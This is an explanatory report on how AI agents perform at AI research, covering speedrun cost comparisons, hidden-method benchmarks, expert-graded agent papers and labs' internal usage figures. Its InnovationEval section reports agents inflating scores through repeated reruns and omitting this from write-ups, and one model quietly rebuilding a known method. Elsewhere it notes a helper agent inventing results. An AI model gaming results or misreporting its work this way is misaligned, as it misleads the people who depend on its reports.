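METR first had to estimate the cost of progress made by people. Two prolific contestants recalled how long six of their records had taken. The total was 142 hours for a combined gain of 9.8%, or a little over 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion, which gave about 10 hours for each 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known times, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

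METR then ran six agents, each with a different model, starting from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend around $10,000 over five days on tokens and GPU time. Afterwards, METR re-ran every solution that an agent reported as progress at least 40 times, because training results vary from run to run. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the one that looks fastest will often keep one that was merely lucky. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that survived re-testing, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Across the six runs, the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300.

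On a graph of speedup against dollars, the human line is straight and rises by 1% for every $2,500. The curve for Opus 4.8 climbs quickly, flattens, and meets the human line at $3,300, where both are at about 1.3%. By $10,000 the agent has gained only about another 0.2 points, while the human line has reached 4%. For $10,000, people would take about 3.4 seconds off the training time, while Opus 4.8 took off about 1.3 seconds.

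METR asked the contest's maintainer to review the agents' changes, and the maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%, but METR didn't adjust its horizons for the rejected changes. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loader, which the agent developed by studying step times in its training logs. One rejected change froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which made it too specific to that exact target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

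### Why agents lead at small budgets and then fall behind

METR sees the same crossing in earlier results from RE-Bench and PaperBench. One reason for the early lead is that getting an agent started takes little time or money. It can read the code in minutes, and its training covered many published methods. One contestant METR interviewed spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning how NanoGPT and the submission process worked. At $150 an hour, that is $10,500, more than the planned budget for a whole agent run.

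Even if $1,000 of agent work achieves more than $1,000 of human work, a developer can't keep that lead just by buying the agent's work ten times. METR explains why with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which the possible improvements are like apples on a tree and the agent can reach only some of them.

Suppose an agent can find only ten improvements, each worth 0.1% and each costing $100 to find. The agent gains 1% for its first $1,000, whereas people would need $2,500. Spending a second $1,000 on the agent adds nothing, because another run can only find the same ten improvements. People continue to make gains at their usual rate and match the agent's 1% at $2,500, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

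In this example, a developer would save the most, $1,500, if it stopped paying the agent at $1,000 and gave the rest of the work to people. If it kept paying the agent until $2,500, it would save nothing. METR calls the amount saved by switching at the best moment the "cost saving". It thinks this measure reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds it harder to explain and to estimate.

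The model also implies that an agent's results depend on who worked on the problem before. People pick from all over the tree, so their earlier work doesn't change the share of remaining apples that an agent can reach. But earlier agents will have mostly taken apples the next agent could have reached. Record 78 already included some agent-made improvements, so METR expected its agents to improve on it less than they would have on purely human work.

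Much of what the agents did fits this picture. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. One human contestant tried about 30 ideas over three days, most of which failed, and found a new way of arranging the network's attention layers that gained 3.1%. That took about 28 hours, or $4,200 of labour. But the better agents, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, kept improving by roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. People still overtake these agents because, on METR's straight line, people's gains double when their spending doubles.

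The straight line can only be an approximation, since improvements normally get harder to find. METR uses a standard growth model in which the effort for a 1% gain is proportional to *A*<sup>β</sup>, where *A* is the training speed already reached (this β is unrelated to the one in the time horizon). Between training times of 3 minutes and 1.5 minutes, *A* doubled while the cost of a 1% gain hardly changed, so 2<sup>β</sup> is about 1 and β is about 0. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range, but the $10,000 comparison covers only a few per cent.

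If an agent's curve never fell below the human line, the agent would have no expenditure horizon. METR suggests that if this were true across frontier AI R&D, many definitions of automated AI R&D would be met.

### How far to trust the dollar figures

The human cost is the least certain number. One of the two contestants estimated that he also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR left out. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contestants gave for the records they discussed. Including those hours would roughly double the cost of his gains. METR also left out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. To test how much such errors might matter, METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher human cost. The table also shows the speedup at which the two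 curves meet.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR expected the speedup at the crossing to change less than the horizon. It does if people are more expensive than METR assumed, because the agents' curves are nearly flat by then. If people are cheaper, the crossing moves back to the steep part of the curve, the agents' advantage almost disappears, and the order of the two models changes. The $3,300 horizon is therefore no more reliable than the guess that people need $2,500.

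METR also thinks its harness wasted money. The agents had 32 GPUs constantly available and ran many experiments, which made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The human contestants spent far less on computing, only about $3,000 to $4,000 each in total, which METR left out of the human cost. A better harness would make the agents' gains cheaper, but it probably wouldn't lengthen their horizons much. An agent whose gains stop at 1.5% can't have a horizon above $3,750, because that is what people would spend to get the same gain.

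Prior knowledge of the contest may have inflated the agents' results. In earlier runs that started from a five-minute record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", so METR discarded those runs as evidence. METR found no sign that any model knew the records after number 78, but it couldn't rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the contest.

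The comparison also leaves out people working with agents, even though much AI research now happens this way. METR would expect a mixed team to outperform people alone and agents alone if the people chose well when to use the agent, though it cites evidence from Becker and colleagues (2025) that people can do worse with AI than without it. METR's conclusion that agents have had minimal effect on progress in NanoGPT so far therefore applies only to agents working alone.

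### The optimiser version of the contest

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, has more runs and newer models. It uses a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds, so most of the gains come from improving the optimiser. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect did 153 runs across 18 models, and each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train a model with its recipe eight times and beat the target loss by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

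| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (better of two harnesses) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
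| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

These gains are much larger than those in METR's runs. Opus 4.8 removed about 8% of the steps in Prime Intellect's runs, and Fable 5 removed 17%, whereas Opus 4.8 removed 1.5% of the training time in METR's. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. METR's agents began with a recipe that people had already improved 77 times. Prime Intellect's agents began much further from the record, and their winning methods all resembled ones in the existing literature. METR's figures suggest that such borrowing can be cheap. In the early part of the speedrun, when most records imported or adapted known techniques, a 1% gain cost people only about $200.

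Prime Intellect doesn't estimate what the human record cost, so nobody can calculate an expenditure horizon from its results. But Fable 5's long run shows that an agent can make good use of a large budget. It had closed about 41% of the gap after a day and about twice that by the end.

Small differences between models are unreliable, because two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, the same distance as between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at that point. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the final results also depend partly on which runs it selected and on how long they ran, which varied widely. The lead of Fable 5 and Opus 5 is more reliable, because they stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared the best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal output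 tokens.

Most models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method, row normalisation, because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to old failures after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had examined before. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slight overestimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

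This is evidence of skill at designing experiments and analysing results, two stages of research that are easy to miss when looking only at a final score. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, though. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the models are incapable of inventing one or whether the contest, with its quick feedback and single number to improve, gives them too little reason to try.

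## Testing open-ended research

Prime Intellect's agents were looking for a better training recipe that was known to exist, and a single number showed how far they still had to go. Researchers with a new question usually have neither advantage. To test agents on open-ended research, evaluators have hidden a published method and asked them to find one as good, sent AI-written papers to conference reviewers, and had experts grade an agent's answer to a question the experts had spent months researching.

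### Hiding a method that people have already found

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) made five tasks from papers that had won some distinction at a major AI conference in 2025. They started with 1,387 papers, cut the list to 90 with a language model and simple filters, and picked five by hand. One presents a better way to split materials-science text into tokens, and another presents a way to explain a model's predictions about time series. For each task, they deleted the paper's method from its code and kept the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods it was meant to beat. They also temporarily restored the deleted method to check that it still got roughly the published scores.

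The agent must develop its own method, using one GPU and no more than 24 hours. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings in which the method should work.

An agent built on GPT-5 tried each task three times. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs, on the time-series task, where it also beat the method in the paper. On average, it got valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and its scores stopped rising after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute this partly to impatience, overconfidence in weak hypotheses and trouble running experiments in parallel. Two commercial harnesses, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, were similarly unreliable.

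The agent succeeded in one of three runs on one task and in none of the 12 runs on the other four. One success in 15 might be good enough for a developer with a scoring script to recognise it, since a run costs about $10 to $20 in model use, or at most $300 for all 15. But these results give no reason to think that a few more attempts would have solved the other four tasks.

In InnovationEval, Epoch AI tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, 125 times the most that a ResearchGym run can use, to develop a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The method hidden from the agents was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and SDPO was too recent to be in either model's training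 data.

Neither model found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope. That gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique produced no gain, though Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited this model's abilities in frontier AI R&D, which may have reduced its performance.

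These percentages are a stricter measure than ResearchGym's scores, because ResearchGym divides the agent's result by the published one and so includes credit for what existing methods already achieve. Suppose the existing method scores 60 and the published method, which is hidden from the agent, scores 70. An agent that reaches 63.5 has made 35% of the gain, but its ResearchGym score would be 63.5/70, or 0.91. An agent that submitted the existing method unchanged would get 0.86.

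Both agents in Epoch AI's test also claimed more than they had found. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, so chance alone raised their scores. If results vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of the same method will score on average about 1.5 points above the method's true mean. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up at all. A developer that used such agents would have to pay somebody to check every result.

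Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which made the task easier and spoiled it as a test of invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that agents still have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. They also think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

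SDPO is a demanding standard because it worked. Researchers who spent the same months on ideas that failed have no published result to compare with the agents'. An agent that falls short of SDPO in one project may therefore still be as good as many researchers. But a developer that had given this problem to Sol or Fable 5 wouldn't have got SDPO or anything nearly as useful.

FrontierML, a benchmark that Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, leaves more of the design to the agent, which develops its own experiments and metrics. The agent has 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs for each of the 25 machine-learning problems. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models tested fell below the target.

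### Sending AI-written papers to reviewers

In peer review, researchers in a field read a submitted paper and advise a conference or journal on whether to accept it. Human researchers go through the same process, and it places no limits on the method or the result. Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper can't mark it down for being the work of an AI system.

AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, using a branching search to explore many lines of work. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. With only three papers, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%. Workshops are also smaller meetings attached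 to the main conference and usually take shorter, more preliminary work.

According to Intology, its system Zochi met a higher standard in 2025, when the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, accepted a Zochi paper. The paper describes an automated way to get language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. But people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference reviewers' criticisms. Such answers can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted, so the acceptance is partly a result of human work.

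Kirgis and colleagues consider a paper's acceptance weak evidence of research ability, even when the system had no such help. Generating another paper costs little, and a developer can submit many and report only the successes, much as an evaluator can report only the best of many runs. AI Scientist-v2's developers disclosed that they submitted three papers and that one was accepted, which makes the result easier to interpret.

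Reviewers also disagree with one another. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee accepts about 25 of every 100 papers and rejects about half of the other's choices, the two disagree on about 25 papers. If they each chose 25 at random, they would disagree on 37 or 38. So reviewers do recognise quality to some extent, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

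Some of the disagreement comes from overload. Submissions have grown so fast that conferences use software to match papers to reviewers, and papers often go to people who don't know the subject well. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. A false result in a well-written paper has a fair chance of getting past a reviewer who has only a few hours.

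### Asking people who already know the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the research question well enough to recognise bad work. In their shadow evaluations, an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. Because the findings aren't public, the agent can't look them up or have seen them in training.

One question came from a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Language models show stable patterns of behaviour, or personas. The agent had to find out whether a persona can be broken down into traits that a researcher can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits could vary independently, and a test on some behaviour it hadn't trained for.

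The other question came from a University of Toronto team that studied TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data stop resembling the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed without reducing accuracy. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and rely on a property specific to this family of models.

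The authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution and helped set the budgets. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 of API credit to run the model, further credit for GPUs, a Linux machine and access to the open web. It could also get its drafts reviewed by three outside AI tools and by a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. The deadline was five days, and Kirgis and colleagues later added a sixth. They stepped in two other times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

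The authors then graded the papers as if they were reviewing for a top conference.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 | unprincipled choice of data and experiments; conclusions that didn't follow |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 | dense writing that hid what mattered |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 | limited interest compared with earlier work |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 | some new datasets and methods, but mostly built on earlier work |
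| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 | reject; strong reject |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 | |

Both papers would have failed even before review, because they ran onto a tenth page and NeurIPS allows nine.

### How the two projects went wrong

The team identified five recurring failures after spending more than a hundred hours, by AI as Normal Technology's count, with the agents' logs. The one that most shaped the papers was poor judgement about what counts as good enough evidence. The agents started with ambitious hypotheses but soon dropped them after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the Toronto author who graded it, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every other attempt would fail.

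The agents also used criticism poorly. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the problems that human experts later found. For example, it objected that the Personas agent had picked traits that were unusually easy to separate. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, until the papers were honest but had little substance. A researcher might instead have found better data or designed a harder test.

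Both agents reran individual experiments when reviewers complained, but neither abandoned its overall approach after the first day, although they could have started fresh copies of the model without the failed attempts in context. The Personas agent had planned to compare three methods over 42 hours, but it got some positive results from the first and settled on it after five hours.

The runs cost $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available, according to R&D World, leaving plenty of money for another attempt. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work far more slowly. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, and the leaderboard's operators had to prompt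 it to continue each time.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on page limits and exploration time early on but later ignored them. This is more likely in long runs, because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. The harness has to keep summarising earlier work to fit that limit, and the summaries can omit instructions.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators. Eleven answered a question about engineering, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who also found a few results interesting. Earlier work showed that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in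 others. The Personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the mistake before it reached the final draft.

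To find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a harness made by Sol's developer. Sol found a dataset with real changes for testing its alarm, an improvement on the mostly artificial changes Opus 4.8 had used. But its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent most of its $3,000 budget testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The money ran out in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining.

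Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance in this project and reported a negative result. In Epoch AI's test, the same model inflated its score with reruns and didn't mention them. This may be because Epoch AI gave it a score to raise, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy a reviewer. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were so few runs, or to the different harnesses. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that an agent that reports honestly on one kind of project will do so on another.

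### What two rejections can establish

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn a weak accept or better. If that were the true rate, two independent papers would both fail 49% of the time, so a forecaster who started at 30% would have little reason to change that estimate much. Kirgis and colleagues reply that grading in such depth takes experts days, and that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two early ones with reasoning turned off. However, all five runs used the same two questions. The logs are better evidence than the grades because they show agents dropping good ideas for bad reasons while they still had time and money left.

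The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Kirgis and colleagues admit this is not ideal but say the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released the reviews so others can check. Bias is a less likely explanation because the AI reviewer, which saw only the paper, made many of the same criticisms. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own, so a preference for familiar approaches should have helped an agent that pursued them properly.

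A more important limitation is that the authors didn't publish grades for their own papers on the same form. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that most human submissions also fail. An AI whose papers miss the standard of a top conference could therefore still be a useful researcher, though this is less likely with grades of 1 and 2 out of 6 than with a narrow rejection.

Two-thirds of the collaborators thought a weak harness might explain a failure. OpenClaw did have a bug that made the agent lose some of its context, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the bug made little difference, because the two papers were about equally bad. They also note that a similar set-up, with the older Opus 4.6, had built and released an iPhone app without help. The Codex run is further evidence that the harness wasn't the main problem, but it covered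 only one question, and the team spent less time adjusting Codex than OpenClaw.

The original authors had months, while the agents had six days. More time would probably have changed little for Opus 4.8, which left most of its money and hours of its time unused. This is less clear for Sol, which ran out of money. Kirgis and colleagues attribute some of the weakness of Sol's experiments to how it spent its budget.

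They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. Their collaborators had more varied expectations and still disagree about what went wrong. Some see a lack of creativity in the logs, and others see bad reasoning or an agent stuck on its first idea. The cause matters to developers because an agent stuck on its first idea might only need a harness that forces it to start again.

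It's unclear how much of AI R&D resembles these two projects. Developers can divide research into smaller tasks, and OpenAI estimates that its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If most progress comes from such tasks, with people choosing them and combining the results, agents could greatly speed up research without writing a good paper alone.

Newer models may also do better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives some evidence on two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It summarises a November 2026 test of six models, including these two, on real tasks from the institute's work. None of the six reached the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies trends in AI rather than building models, so its tasks only partly overlap with AI R&D.

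### Letting AI systems judge research

Expert grading is too slow for testing every new model, so evaluators would like language models to do it. Developers could also use a reliable AI judge's verdicts to train better research agents. Kirgis and colleagues think their results suggest that such a judge is possible, since the AI reviewers found faults that the agents couldn't fix. But both papers were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as often. Evaluators would need to give the same judge good papers as well to find out whether it can tell them from bad ones.

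Even on these two papers, the AI reviewers had weaknesses. The model's own reviewer mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. It mentioned the most serious flaws but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the flaws as about equally important. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

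A larger test of AI judges came from an experiment on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints (papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed). *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks, exchanged about 9,500 messages and founded their own journal. People chose the topics and paid for the computing but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, without being told which were which. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of 10.

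| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Averaging the four rows puts the agents ahead by 8.1 to 7.3, because they lead by about two points on the first two criteria and trail by less than half a point on the others. Somebody looking for new ideas would give novelty and significance more weight and might put the agents behind. The agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and people still had to sort through the results to decide which mattered.

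The high marks for rigour don't necessarily contradict the 1 and 2 out of 4 that the human experts gave for quality in the shadow evaluations, because the papers and the questions were different. Most of the alphaXiv experiments used small open models, so that anyone could check a result by running the code, and Maier reports that the agents kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. The agents of Kirgis and colleagues were similarly careful, providing a single script to reproduce every result, but the experts objected to their choice of experiments, which good records can't fix. An AI judge that gives a lot of credit for good records could still rate such a paper highly.

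The value of a judge's scores depends on whether they agree with an independent measure. Garikaparthi and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Si and colleagues (2025), as evidence that language models' judgments of research correlate poorly with the results when someone carries it out. They also warn that an agent can get a high score from such a judge through superficial novelty. For these reasons, they score ResearchGym by running the code.

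Researchers can test judgement more directly by asking a model to predict the result of an experiment and checking the prediction against the outcome. Wen and colleagues did this with pairs of research ideas, and Foster and colleagues with candidate solutions to AIRS-Bench tasks. Even moderate skill would be useful. Suppose a laboratory repeatedly chooses between two month-long projects, only one of which will work. It would be right half the time if it tossed a coin. Using a model that was right 70% of the time would give it 40% more successful projects from the same staff and GPUs.

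Such a test needs ideas that somebody has already carried out, and it records only whether they raised a score. It doesn't measure what an agent does when its favourite idea fails. In the shadow evaluations, the experts found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, had written in a progress report that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. If the experts had graded only the first hypotheses, the agents would have looked much closer to the human researchers than they did six days later.

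## What laboratories record about AI in their own research

AI companies can see how agents handle research without inventing projects for them, because their own researchers give agents real work every day. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from their internal records, and METR finished an eleven-week examination of Anthropic's.

The figures cover how much researchers use agents, how often agents finish a task unaided, how much faster people work with agents, and how much faster the company's models improve. A big rise in one of these can come with little or no rise in the next.

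Agents can use a lot of computing power without succeeding, since a failed ten-hour run uses as much as a successful one. Even agents that succeed fairly often may not save much time, because somebody has to write the instructions and check the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work takes one hour, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the researcher spends an average of 1 + 0.77 × 3, or about 3.3 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. At a 46% success rate, the average falls to about 2.6 hours, a saving of 13%.

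Even when people work faster, the company's models may not improve at the same rate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more code. Experiments also need GPUs, so a researcher with twice as many ideas ready to test may just wait longer to run them. Models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to agents, such as better data or a larger staff.

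### OpenAI's records

OpenAI published reports in September and November 2026. All the figures in them are self-reported.

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which summarises the November report, says that agent use at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent-workdays" per researcher per day, where one agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used about $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, while the top tenth of users used $23,000 or more. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise since December in output for the typical research employee, though OpenAI doesn't claim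 that its research is going 124 times as fast.

The success rate has grown much less. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, AI's unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the type of work.

| Type of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
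| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for some broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents score well on coding benchmarks, yet they do worse here at building than at analysis. This may be because the tasks differ in length, and because a weak analysis is easier to accept by mistake than code that crashes. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

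These percentages describe the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not all of OpenAI's research. In the September report, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI revised the method for the November report, so comparing September figures with November ones is risky.

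OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had come from. They mostly credited people, and those in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, though models had helped to carry them out. Some who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. These accounts depend on memory, and people may not notice how much an agent's suggestion shaped an idea they think of as their own. Still, the accounts fit the shadow evaluations, in which agents were better at engineering than at deciding what to pursue.

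### When researchers change what they delegate

OpenAI warns in the November report that researchers may give models different tasks as the models improve, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The overall success rate can then change even if the agents' ability doesn't.

Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work to agents. The agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing serving code. If monitoring is 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25, or about 36%. If monitoring rises to 40%, the overall rate is 0.4 × 79 + 0.6 × 25, or about 47%. The overall rate has risen 11 percentage points even though the agents have not improved at either job.

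The mix of tasks could also have hidden some improvement. In September, OpenAI wrote that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length accounts for only part of this change, because a three-hour task with a vague goal is harder than one with a clear goal. If researchers now hand over vaguer tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much agents have improved.

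OpenAI could largely separate the two effects by calculating the success rate for each kind of work every month and always combining those rates in March's proportions. In the invented example, this would give 36% both times. The method can't correct for tasks that become harder within one kind of work, so OpenAI would also need to give new models a fixed sample of old tasks.

### Trials and surveys of how fast people work

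Uplift is the change in people's output or speed caused by using AI. A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure it. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* discusses the trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit AI use.

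The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

That trial can't show how much agents help now. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which predate the agents in OpenAI's records, and they knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. METR has since gathered more data on developers. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, which make up most of the recent evidence on uplift.

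In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people by what factor AI changed the value of their work. They answered 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and thought the highest estimates were probably too high.

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team of 100 that would give up 40 people is treating 60 people with agents as equal to 100 without them. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Having to weigh agents against staff or computing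 power may make people answer more carefully, but nobody had to make the trade.

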